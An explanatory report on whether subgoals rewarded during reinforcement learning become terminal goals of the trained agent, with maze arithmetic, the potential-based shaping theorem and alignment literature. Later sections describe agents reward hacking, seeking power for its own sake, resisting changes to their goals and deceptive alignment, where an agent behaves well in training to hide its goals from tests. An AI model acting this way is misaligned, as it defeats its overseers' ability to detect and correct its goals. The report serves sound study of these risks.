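# Whether subgoals rewarded in training become terminal goals of the trained agent

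## Milestone rewards, and what it means for a goal to be terminal

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment and receives numerical scores, called rewards, for what it does. Training then makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Engineers have used the method to build game-playing programs and robot controllers, and they now use it to train language models for long tasks such as solving mathematics problems or shopping on a website.

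The outcome a designer wants is often so rare that an untrained agent almost never reaches it, so designers commonly add rewards for steps along the way. A household robot might be rewarded for picking up the right pan, although its designer wants a hot meal. Researchers disagree about whether an agent trained like this comes to pursue the steps for their own sake, much as some people seem to want money regardless of what it can buy. Some expect that it will. Others hold that correctly designed extra rewards leave the final goal unchanged. A third group expects the agent to seek reward itself, and a fourth thinks it acquires habits and no terminal goal at all.

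### A maze with a key, a door and a treasure

In Farama's *Door Key*, a standard test environment for reinforcement learning, an agent on a grid must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square on the other side. If it reaches the square, its reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so an agent that uses half its allowed steps earns 0.55. Otherwise it earns zero, even if it picked up the key and opened the door.

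The state is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next: where the agent stands, whether it holds the key, whether the door is open. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Designers usually count later rewards for less, by multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) for each step of delay. The quantity the agent learns to maximize is then the discounted sum

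r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and the value function gives, for each state, the sum the agent can expect from there onwards.

In a simplified maze, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the treasure and no other reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The treasure is 21 steps from the start, so the starting state has a value of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Once the agent has picked up the key, it needs 11 more steps, so the value is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The value has nearly tripled even though picking up the key gives no reward.

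Agents learn such values from experience. After each step, a typical algorithm moves its estimate for the state just left, V(s), slightly towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, r + γV(s′). The treasure's value so spreads backwards through the maze, first to the open door, then to the key, then to the corridor leading to it.

### Why designers pay for milestones

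Nothing spreads backwards until the agent has found the treasure at least once. That can take a very long time if the reward is sparse, meaning it is given only for a rare final outcome. If a route takes N steps and each step offers two actions, one of them fatal, random play succeeds about once in 2ᴺ attempts, which is about once in a million for 20 steps. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) describes the same problem in an Atari game whose first reward is for getting a key. The player has to get down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The chance of getting the key is the product of the chances of doing each of these five things, and random actions produce a reward about once in half a million steps.

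Long tasks for language models have the same structure. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) needed more than 12 million attempts to see one success in a simulated task. They also calculated that if an agent completes each of a task's n steps with probability p, and only the final outcome is rewarded, the learning update's signal-to-noise ratio shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). With p at one half, that factor is about 0.18 for five steps and 0.001 for twenty.

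A milestone reward is a reward for an intermediate step that usually leads towards the final outcome. In the maze, the designer might give a small reward for taking the key and a slightly larger one for opening the door. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on simulated household tasks. When they rewarded only the final outcome, 39 to 47% of attempts completed at least one milestone but failed the task, and so received the same zero reward as attempts that achieved nothing. Their method detects milestones from visible changes, such as an object being picked up or heated, and credits the actions leading up to each one. On the longest tasks it reached 92.9% success, compared with 53.5% for the same model trained on the outcome alone. For agents that operate websites, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving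 Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) favours milestone-based feedback because current agents often get stuck in unproductive loops, unable to identify the next milestone.

Fu and colleagues trained a model on hard mathematics problems with a length limit so tight that it never produced a correct final answer, and all its reward came from milestones. When they later gave it four times the length, it solved more problems than a version trained under a looser limit, which had learned to guess early. So a model can learn to reach a goal when only the steps toward it are rewarded. But its success rate doesn't show whether it would drop a step that had stopped being useful.

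The other common remedy is a curriculum, a planned order of training tasks or rewards that usually runs from easy to hard. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, illustrate it with Quick Chess, a children's course that begins with nothing but pawns on a small board and adds pieces until the game is full chess. (Animal trainers call this sort of thing shaping. In machine learning, reward shaping usually means something narrower: adding extra rewards to the true one to speed up learning.)

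Curricula differ in whether they change what the agent is rewarded for. Salimans and Chen changed only the starting point and never added a reward for reaching an intermediate point. They first placed their agent a single jump away from the key, then moved the start back along a recorded human game each time the agent became reliable enough. This reduced the learning time for a sequence of N actions from exponential in N to roughly N².

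In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) lengthened the task instead, chaining school word problems so that each answer fed into the next problem and rewarding only the last answer. Training on chains of one problem, then two, and so on up to five raised accuracy on five-problem chains from 3.57% to 9.82%. Training on the five-problem chains alone brought no gain on long chains. In this kind of curriculum, the answer to a single problem is at first the whole task and a stage later an unrewarded step, much as pawn promotion is in Quick Chess.

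### What people mean by "the goal"

People who discuss trained agents use the word "goal" in at least three senses, and much of the disagreement about milestones comes from switching between them.

One is what training rewards, a fact about the set-up that the designer can check in the code. In the plain maze, this is the treasure. If the designer has added a milestone reward, it is the treasure and the key.

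The value function can rate a state highly even if that state is only a means to an end. In the plain maze, it correctly gives the key a high value, as the arithmetic above showed, because the key is on the way to the treasure, which is the only thing rewarded. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.5 for picking up the key. The value of the state one step before the pickup rises from about 0.31 to 0.81, but the value of the state just after it stays at 0.35, because the agent has already received the key reward and only the treasure reward remains. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies what goes wrong when a reward function blurs the distinction between means and ends by rewarding a state because good things tend to follow it.

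The third sense is what the trained agent pursues in situations it has not met before, and this is the sense that matters for whether milestones become terminal goals. Neither the reward code nor the values learned in training determine it, since two policies can behave identically in every training maze but differently in a new one.

Some writers merge the senses by definition. In *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry last updated in 2014, JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek take the terminal value of an artificial general intelligence with a reward function to be the maximization of that function. That usage leaves little to investigate. The four views disagree about whether the agent ends up aiming at reward, at what is rewarded, or at neither, so it is better for the definition to leave that question open.

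### Terminal goals, instrumental goals and a test

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it leads to something else. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant watching her choose cannot tell which, but it would help her by offering more vegetables in the first case and a healthier ice cream in the second.

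The same goal can also be terminal at one level and instrumental at another. For example, opening the door is the purpose of getting the key, but it is also a means of reaching the treasure. In this report, a "terminal" goal is one at the top of the agent's own hierarchy, whatever its designer intended.

Ordinary behaviour doesn't show whether a goal is terminal, so one has to change the situation. In the devaluation test, which psychologists developed in experiments on rats, the experimenter makes the end worthless or cuts its link to the means, then checks whether the subject still pursues the means. In the maze, the simplest version is to leave the door open, which makes the key useless, and see whether the agent still fetches it. The other version keeps the door locked and makes the treasure worthless.

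The open door works as a test because it separates value from reward. If only the treasure is rewarded, two states in a maze with an open door have the same value when they differ only in whether the agent holds the key, so a correct value function does not favour holding it. If picking up the key is also rewarded, that reward remains even when the door is open.

The test needs some care in the set-up:

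- The key has to lie off the direct route. An agent that picks it up in passing has given nothing up for it.
- The agent must be able to perceive that the door is open, and to make use of the fact. Otherwise the detour may be an honest mistake about the means.
- No reward for the key should be on offer during the test, and ideally the agent should have no grounds to expect one. An agent that fetches the key for the payment wants the payment.

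If the agent walks straight to the treasure when the key is useless, the key was instrumental, at least in mazes like that one. If it fetches the key anyway, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may want the key for its own sake or may only have a habit of walking to keys. Blocking the usual path would help distinguish the two. An agent that finds a new route to the useless key behaves much more as if it wanted the key than one that keeps walking into the obstacle.

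### How a milestone could become an end

There are three routes by which this could happen, and they call for different evidence.

The reward itself may make staying at the milestone the best choice. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 0.1 for every pickup, and the agent can put the key down again. Dropping the key and retrieving it then earns 0.1 every second step. For an agent holding the key, repeating this is worth about 0.47, while going on to the treasure is worth 0.35. In their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warn that if a designer rewards subgoals, "the agent might find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal", as when a chess program takes pieces but loses the game. They advise leaving the reward alone and putting the designer's hunches into the starting estimates of the value function, where experience can correct them.

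Milestone rewards can also go wrong without a loop. Suppose the designer gives one point each for the key, the door and the treasure, and there is a gap in the wall. An agent that takes the key, opens the door and stops earns two points, while an agent that climbs through the gap to the treasure earns one. Fu and colleagues fix this by giving an agent that reaches the end full credit for every milestone, so that no failed attempt can outscore a successful one. A theorem about reward shaping identifies a class of extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged. When designers do make the mistake, a small error may not be much safer than a large one. Marklund and colleagues construct a case in which treating a means as an end even slightly leads to the worst possible outcome.

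An agent can also generalize wrongly when the reward is correct. If the door was locked in every training maze, "fetch the key, then go to the treasure" and "get to the treasure by any means" always earned the same reward, so training could not favour one over the other. When an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues a different goal in new situations, researchers call it goal misgeneralization. This can happen without a milestone reward.

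Finally, an agent may keep pursuing a milestone after the reward for it stops. A designer might reward the agent for getting the key during the first half of training and only for reaching the treasure afterwards, as curricula often do. As long as the doors stay locked, fetching the key remains useful, so the later training gives the agent no reason to unlearn it. But if the doors are open and the treasure is 6 steps away directly and 20 by way of the key, the detour cuts the treasure's discounted value from 0.59 to 0.14. An agent that meets enough such mazes has a strong incentive to stop fetching the key.

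These cases can look identical in a single test maze with an open door, because in each the agent may collect a key it does not need. Telling them apart requires the training record and, preferably, a second agent trained in the same mazes with a reward only for the treasure. If the second agent also collects the unneeded key, the milestone reward is probably not the cause.

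## The view that rewarded milestones become ends in themselves

On this view, an agent rewarded for every key it collects will come to want the keys themselves. It will still collect them when every door is open and it doesn't need them to reach the treasure, though it may want the treasure as well. Some writers call this change from an instrumental goal to a terminal one "intrinsification", and they explain it by association. If some condition keeps occurring when an agent achieves its goals, the agent may learn to seek that condition for its own sake, as people are said to do with money.

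### Subgoal stomp

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, was already discussing this worry in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). He called it "subgoal stomp", meaning that a subgoal overrides the higher goal it should serve. In his example, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and the AI turns the whole solar system into computing hardware for the task, killing the person who wanted the answer. This might happen because the AI fails to look far enough ahead, or because its designers made the solution its highest goal when they wanted it only as a means to something else.

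*Subgoal stomp*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, distinguishes two cases. An agent's goals can shift until a former subgoal becomes its top goal, or a designer can assign the wrong goal from the start. As an example of the second case, a software manager who wants good software may pay staff a bonus for every bug they find and fix, and the staff, who want the bonus, may respond by producing bugs that are easy to fix. A designer who rewards a milestone is also rewarding something they want only as a means. Those who expect intrinsification further claim that the milestone becomes the agent's own top goal.

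Yudkowsky considered that claim too, as people kept asking him whether an AI that was curious only in the service of some higher goal might find curiosity more interesting and drop the rest. He imagined that while the AI solves a chess problem, pulses of positive feedback could strengthen its thoughts about curiosity until those thoughts take over. He rejected this story as human psychology projected onto a machine. In the AI he had in mind, an explicit goal system calculates what is desirable, and a subgoal lasts only as long as it serves a higher goal. Positive feedback might direct more computing power to a useful shortcut, but it could not rewrite the highest goal. He added in passing that the "strength" of a thought might make sense in a neural network. That exception now applies to typical agents, which are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens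 whatever came before a reward.

### The argument, premise by premise

The modern argument begins with how training changes a network. A common rule adjusts the network's parameters after each action a in state s by an amount proportional to

(G − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. G is the discounted reward that followed, and b is the reward the agent could have expected. When G exceeds b, the update strengthens whatever in the network produced the action. If the agent turned left, that could be a tendency to turn left on seeing a key, or reasoning that the key opens a door. The reward is the same in both cases. Nobody disputes this premise, because it only describes the algorithm.

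Milestones also bring rewards sooner and more often than the final outcome does. Suppose the designer of the simplified maze again gives a reward of 0.5 for the key, which the agent picks up on step 10, and 1 for the treasure. Discounted to the start of the attempt, the key's reward is worth about 0.19 and the treasure's only 0.12. Early in training the gap is much wider. If the agent gets the key in a tenth of its attempts, and goes on to the treasure in a tenth of those, the key contributes about sixteen times as much to its expected discounted reward as the treasure does.

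*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gives another reason to expect agents to learn about milestones first. It considers trained networks that search for plans and score them against an internal objective. To aim at the treasure, such a network has to model how its actions lead to the key and how the key leads to the treasure. Knowing how the key leads to the treasure is of little use until the network knows how to get the key. Training that improves the network in small steps would therefore tend to make it good at getting keys before it understands what they are for.

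Learning to pursue the milestone early does not guarantee that the agent will keep it as a goal, however. Once the agent collects the key on every attempt, it expects the 0.5, so that reward no longer makes G larger than b. Most of the remaining learning signal comes from the treasure, which the agent still sometimes misses. Hubinger and colleagues expect agents to become competent at pursuing stand-in goals first, and then possibly to move closer to the intended goal.

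Milestones are also often easier to recognize. Designers choose them partly for that reason, as Wang and colleagues did when they rewarded visible changes. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a network is under similar pressure to adopt goals it can easily recognize, using human evolution as an example. A person's idea of food or pain can be very simple because people sense both directly. To care about spreading their genes instead, early humans would have needed an inborn model of DNA, which they could not observe. Many more goals also correlate with the rewarded goal than match it, so some of the correlated goals will probably be simpler than the rewarded one.

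This premise holds better for some tasks than for others. In *Door Key*, the green square is as easy to see as the key, so the key has no advantage. But a program that passes its tests is much easier to recognize than one that will still serve its users in five years. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a companion to the advanced AI scenario *AI 2027*, calls predicting which concepts a network will find easy to adopt as goals "more an art than a science".

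The next premise is that valuing milestones directly saves computation. An agent that wants only the treasure has to work out, whenever it sees a key, whether the key will help. An agent that values keys in themselves can skip this step. Hubinger and colleagues describe the stored preference as work done in advance during training, which leaves the agent more computation for planning. They point out that without such preferences, a child could learn not to stub its toe only by realizing that stubbing it would slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

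The saving in computation is worthwhile only if the means leads to the end reliably enough. In the earlier open-door maze, an unnecessary trip to the key reduces the agent's discounted value by 0.45. If checking the door lowers it by the equivalent of 0.01 in every maze, always fetching the key is the better policy as long as fewer than about one door in 45 is open. If no door is ever open in training, checking has no benefit. Hubinger and colleagues expect the pressure toward stand-in goals to grow with the complexity of the environment, because there is more to work out and there are more possible stand-ins. Developers who penalize slow computation would add to this pressure.

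A key is an end for an agent only if the agent uses it as the target of its plans. Storing a rule is not enough, since a value function also stores the worth of a key without the agent wanting the key for its own sake. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. The robot cleans well in training, but when it is given a way to scatter the dust again, it does so in order to keep sweeping. A robot that had only stored sweeping as a shortcut to a clean floor would have no reason to scatter the dust.

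The last premise is that some milestones help with many tasks. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) predict in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that a network is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training on them could repeatedly reinforce the goal of acquiring resources. If an agent trains on 100 tasks, each with a different end, and 80 of the tasks require money, then getting money helps it earn reward in 80 tasks, while each end helps in only one. Varied training breaks many accidental correlations. For example, if a maze agent has always found its cheese in the top right corner, moving the cheese will teach it that the corner is irrelevant. The correlation between money and reward is harder to break this way because money really is useful in most of the tasks.

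### From a strong tendency to a terminal goal

These premises give reasons to expect a strong and early tendency to pursue milestones, but none of them is about terminal goals. The conclusion also requires that the agent still pursue a milestone when it serves no further purpose. Ngo and colleagues define a network's goals as the outcomes it consistently tries to bring about, and they acknowledge in an endnote that this covers both means and ends. They add that only terminal goals would qualify on a strict reading of "consistently", because the network would have to pursue the outcome even when it was not useful, which is what an open door tests.

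Another of their endnotes makes this conclusion less secure. They write that a milestone need not correlate perfectly with reward, because the network may learn the goal together with narrow exceptions for the few cases where the two diverge. An agent that has learned "fetch keys, except when the door is open" would pass the open-door test. It would look like an agent that treats keys as a means, at least until it met a case its exceptions did not cover, such as a door with a broken lock. Whether the milestone becomes an end in itself therefore depends largely on how many such cases training contains and how widely the agent generalizes from them.

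A designer can confirm from the algorithm and the reward scheme that rewards strengthen what precedes them and that milestones bring reward sooner. Experiments are needed to determine which goals are simple for a particular network, how much computation a stored preference saves, how far training on many tasks reinforces the same milestone, and whether the result acts as a terminal goal. In one experiment with a simple game, agents kept collecting keys they could not use, although only opening chests had earned them a reward.

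As the locked-door mazes showed, an agent's behaviour in training cannot establish whether it wants a milestone for its own sake. Hubinger and colleagues add that the timing of rewards may not help either. In their example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and only the light earns a reward. Because the reward arrives with the light rather than the press, its timing in principle indicates that the light is the intended goal. But training selects agents by what they do, and an agent that wants button presses acts just like one that wants light. If a designer also rewards the press to speed up learning, the timing becomes misleading, because part of the reward now arrives with the press.

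### Power and resources as ends

An agent that wanted keys for their own sake would be a nuisance, but the same argument applies to money, computing power and influence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, including resources, better technology and their own survival. Kokotajlo considers the possibility that training turns such instrumental goals into terminal ones. An AI might develop something like curiosity because learning important things is often useful, or a drive to accumulate resources because doing so is often useful. It might even come to dislike repetition, because trying something new often helps in highly repetitive situations. Goals of this kind are also called "convergent final goals".

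In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo also distinguishes AIs that seek power for the sake of other goals from AIs that seek it for its own sake, and he notes that the second possibility had received little attention. An agent that wants computing power only to prove a theorem has no use for it once it has the proof, whether it found the proof itself or was given it, whereas an agent that wants computing power as an end would keep what it has and try to get more. Bostrom notes that people do not usually have a drive to file tax returns, although filing helps them avoid trouble that would interfere with almost anything else they want.

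The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, though, because an agent that wants resources only as a means may still not stop acquiring them. Bostrom also imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. When it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent will continue as long as it has nothing better to do. The two kinds of agent differ in how they respond to drawbacks. If another check had even a modest drawback, the paperclip maker would soon stop checking. An agent that valued resources for themselves would keep acquiring them despite such drawbacks, and might give up some of its paperclips to get more.

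Kokotajlo gives a milder example. Suppose developers first train an agent on thousands of computer games and later on office work. Since many games have a score, the agent might come to want higher scores. If someone then added a score counter to its work messaging program, the counter would distract it somewhat from its job. The agent might weigh the score against its other goals, or it might care about scores only in certain situations. Either way, the milestone would be only one of the agent's terminal goals.

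Kokotajlo and two colleagues also considered a hypothetical AI from the *AI 2027* scenario that can do all the work of a research engineer. They gave probabilities of 50%, 80% and 50% that stand-in goals, including convergent ones such as power, would feature prominently in its behaviour. They allowed that the intended goals could feature prominently too. The figures are guesses, and the forecasters say they are extremely uncertain.

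Their forecast also raises the good objection that the developers' intended goal correlates with reward in training too, so the agent might learn that goal instead. A consistent correlation with reward cannot by itself favour the key over the treasure. Predicting that the agent will come to value the milestone requires assuming that the milestone is simpler, easier to compute or common to more tasks, and these assumptions have the least direct evidence.

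### Would a rational agent let its goals change?

Bostrom's paper contains an argument that seems to rule out milestones becoming ends in themselves. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent them from changing. An agent that wants treasure and foresees that it will come to want keys instead should expect to end up with less treasure, and should resist the change. The Alignment Forum entry states without qualification that a sufficiently intelligent system will not allow its goals to change.

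Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more. He also lists cases in which an agent might deliberately change even a final goal, either to win the trust of others or because it wants to become a certain kind of agent. For example, people who decide to have a child often expect to value the child for its own sake later, even if they do not particularly like children now.

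One of his exceptions, which concerns storage, is close to the computation-saving argument. If part of an agent's goals takes a lot of memory or computation and is very unlikely to affect any decision, the agent has a reason to discard it. An agent that expected every door to be locked might therefore replace a complicated goal with a simple liking for keys. But it would do this only if it judged that the difference would hardly ever matter, so the exception does not explain how a means could replace an end that the agent still had a use for.

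The main reply to Bostrom is that, as Ngo and colleagues point out, an optimization algorithm selects an agent's goals during training, rather than the agent itself. The algorithm selects for goals that produce low training loss and goals that the network is predisposed to learn, such as simple ones. It changes the parameters after each round of attempts whether or not the agent would approve of the result.

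The reply is stronger because milestone rewards have the most influence early in training, when the agent rarely reaches the final outcome and may have no settled goal to defend. If the agent learns to pursue keys at that stage, the key is its first goal, not a means that became an end. The open question is whether later training reduces it to a means. People who compare agents to misers have a different process in mind, since misers are supposed to have wanted money for what it could buy before they wanted it for itself.

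Bostrom's argument becomes relevant again once an agent has a settled goal and understands that it is in training. Ngo and colleagues describe how an agent with long-term goals might then earn high rewards on purpose so that training would leave those goals alone, which they call deceptive alignment. But the agent would protect whichever goals it had by then. If it already valued keys for their own sake, it might ignore them whenever a door was open in training and go back to collecting them afterwards, so an open-door test during training would miss the problem. Bostrom's argument would then give as much reason to doubt that later training could correct the goal as to doubt that training would have changed it in the first place.

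The objection is strongest for an agent that keeps learning after its release, because it may start that learning with settled goals and enough understanding to protect them. Yudkowsky thought that such a system would regard stray habits as errors. In his example, a programmer asks an AI for the time every day between 6:22 and 6:53 p.m. After eight weeks he asks at 7:13, and the AI, used to beginning its answer with "six", tells him it is 6:13. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could foresee such mistakes would want to prevent them, and could do so by recording which subgoal each shortcut served and dropping the shortcut when the subgoal lapsed. Reinforcement learning gives a network no such record. The network has to learn what a key is for from the mazes it trains in, and if every door in them is locked, training does little to teach it this.

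## The view that well-designed shaping leaves the final goal unchanged

In the 1990s, people who trained agents with extra rewards found that the agents collected those rewards without completing the task, which is a simpler problem than a lasting desire for keys. Researchers responded with a rule for designing extra rewards that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. On the view built on this rule, an agent stuck on a milestone is a sign of a badly designed reward, and the designer can correct it without giving up milestone rewards.

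### A bicycle and a soccer robot

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a particular place. At first they rewarded it for heading towards the goal and did not penalise it for heading away. According to a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on shaping, the agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Each lap gave it a net gain in reward.

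Another lecture, Parr's *Shaping* (2024), describes a similar failure in robot soccer. The designer wants the robot to score and adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot then "vibrates" beside the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score.

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal that gives a reward of 100. Each move along the row gives −1, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move forward. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the pair gives 1, and an agent that moves back and forth for long enough collects more than the goal's reward. Subtracting 3 for each move back fixes this, because a step forward and a step back then total −2, as they did before the designer added anything.

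### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

At each step, the agent receives an extra reward equal to the discounted potential of the state it enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. The optimal policies are the same with this extra reward as without it, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

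The proof only requires adding up the extra rewards. If a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does the term for every other state in the middle of the run. They all cancel, leaving

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, γᴺ shrinks to zero, and so does the first term. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best possible total with shaping also falls 0.1 short without it.

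### The key and the treasure, with numbers

Suppose the treasure is worth 10 and γ is 0.9. The agent stands next to the key. It can pick up the key on its first step, open the door on its second and reach the treasure on its third. It can also put the key down again.

If the designer gives a flat bonus of 5 for every pickup, an agent that picks up and drops the key forever receives 5 on every second step. This is worth 5 + 0.81 × 5 + 0.81² × 5 + … = 5/(1 − 0.81), or about 26.3. Going on to the treasure is worth only 5 + 0.81 × 10 = 13.1, so the best policy under this reward never opens the door.

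Now suppose the designer uses a potential of 5 for holding the key and 0 for not holding it. Picking it up gives a reward of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and putting it down gives a reward of −5. A full loop gives 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by repeating it.

An agent that continues to the treasure earns 4.5 for the pickup. On the next step, when it opens the door, it loses 0.5, because 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. At the treasure the potential drops to zero, so the agent earns 10 − 5 = 5. Discounted to the start, these rewards total 4.5 − 0.45 + 4.05 = 8.1, the same as the treasure would have been worth without the milestone reward.

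The same arithmetic applies to the open-door test. In this second maze, the door is open and the agent can reach the treasure in three steps, or in five if it detours to pick up the key on its second step.

| What the agent does | Treasure only | Flat bonus of 5 per pickup | Potential of 5 for holding the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door: picks up and drops the key forever | 0 | 26.3 | 0 |
| Locked door: fetches the key, then the treasure | 8.1 | 13.1 | 8.1 |
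| Open door: goes straight to the treasure | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Open door: fetches the key first | 6.6 | 11.1 | 6.6 |

Giving the flat bonus only once per run would stop the loop but not the detour, which involves only one pickup. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes more generally that a one-time milestone bonus prevents repeated collection but can still change which route the agent prefers. With the potential, the detour lowers the agent's total reward by 1.5, just as it would if the treasure were the only reward. So if open doors occur in training, an agent with a well-designed milestone reward has as much reason to learn to ignore useless keys as an agent without one.

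### What happens with other kinds of reward

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive factor, any change that is not potential-based may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer can assume more about the environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions that this means only that no other form is safe in every environment. A flat bonus may still be harmless in a particular one. For example, if the agent cannot drop the key and every door is locked, a bonus of 5 for the key does not change the best policy.

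But small departures from the formula can matter. Parr notes that designers sometimes leave out the discount factor and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward. In the locked maze, the agent then gets 5 for picking up the key and no penalty for holding it. If the treasure is worth 10, fetching it is still the best choice. But if the treasure is worth only 4, going on to it yields 5 + 0.81 × (4 − 5) = 4.19, while picking up the key and standing still forever yields 5. With the discount factor included, the agent gets a penalty of 0.5 for every step it holds the key, and these penalties eventually cancel the 4.5 it got for picking it up.

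Shaping can also change which action the agent prefers when a run stops after a few steps, because the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With γ at 0.9, an agent one step away from both gets 109 for taking the first exit and 900 for taking the second. In this example, shaping reverses the agent's choice for any γ above about 0.1.

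Grześ had earlier suggested giving no extra reward on the final move, but the same difference in potentials can arise one move earlier. The solution is to treat the potential as zero in whatever state a run ends, even an ordinary state the agent is in when time runs out. That state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. In the maze, an agent still holding the key at the time limit loses the 5 it received earlier.

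### A milestone reward as a starting estimate

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why these rewards behave so differently from ordinary ones. His proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm moves that estimate by a fraction of its error. For a learner that receives shaping rewards, the error is

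r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Wiewiora compared this learner with another that gets no shaping rewards but whose estimates all start higher by Φ(s). The error of the unshaped learner is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

which is the same expression in a different order. Given the same experiences, the two learners make the same updates forever. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), but that difference is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect which action looks best. The learners therefore behave identically under any rule that depends only on the differences between actions, as nearly all common rules do.

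A potential of 5 for the key is thus equivalent to an initial estimate that the agent's prospects are better by 5 when it holds the key. Experience can then correct the estimate, as it can with the starting values that Sutton and Barto recommend. The designer has given the key a value without making it part of what the agent is ultimately rewarded for. In the three-state model of Marklund and colleagues, the problem arises because the designer adds an estimate of value to the reward itself. Using the same estimate as a potential would avoid this problem.

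The ideal potential is the true value function. In the locked maze, the true values are 8.1 before the pickup, 9 with the key in hand and 10 with the door open. If the designer uses these as potentials, each correct move earns zero. The pickup, for example, earns 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0. A wasted step at the start earns 0.9 × 8.1 − 8.1 = −0.81. The agent can then find the best route by looking one step ahead and avoiding moves that earn a negative reward.

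Designers rarely know the true values, but they can often estimate progress. Klassen describes a test by Ng and colleagues in which an agent has to visit four numbered flags on a grid in order and then go to a goal, with a reward of -1 per step. Ng and colleagues estimated the steps remaining from the number of flags already collected and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. If the whole trip takes about 40 steps, each flag raises the potential by 8, because about 8 fewer steps remain. These are milestone rewards, and the theorem fully covers them.

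### Potentials that change during training

Bahrpeyma reviews Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko's (2012) extension of the theorem, which allows the potential to change during training, so a designer can help the agent early on and then withdraw the help. The shaping reward for each step is the discounted potential in force when the agent arrives at the new state, minus the potential that was in force when it left the old one. If the designer lowers the key's potential from 5 to 4 while the agent is holding it, the reward for that step is 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −1.4, and the potentials still cancel in the sum. Many modern algorithms store old experiences and learn from them again later, and the cancellation fails if the software recalculates only one of the two potentials in a stored step.

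Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, go further by letting the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced since training began. (A BAMDP, or Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, is a model that treats what the agent has learned so far as part of its state.) Such a potential can reward discovery. In the maze, it could rise the first time the agent ever picks up a key and then stay constant. They prove that if such a potential never falls and has an upper limit, its influence fades by itself. For any margin, however small, there is a point in training after which the best policy under the shaped reward stays within that margin of the true optimum.

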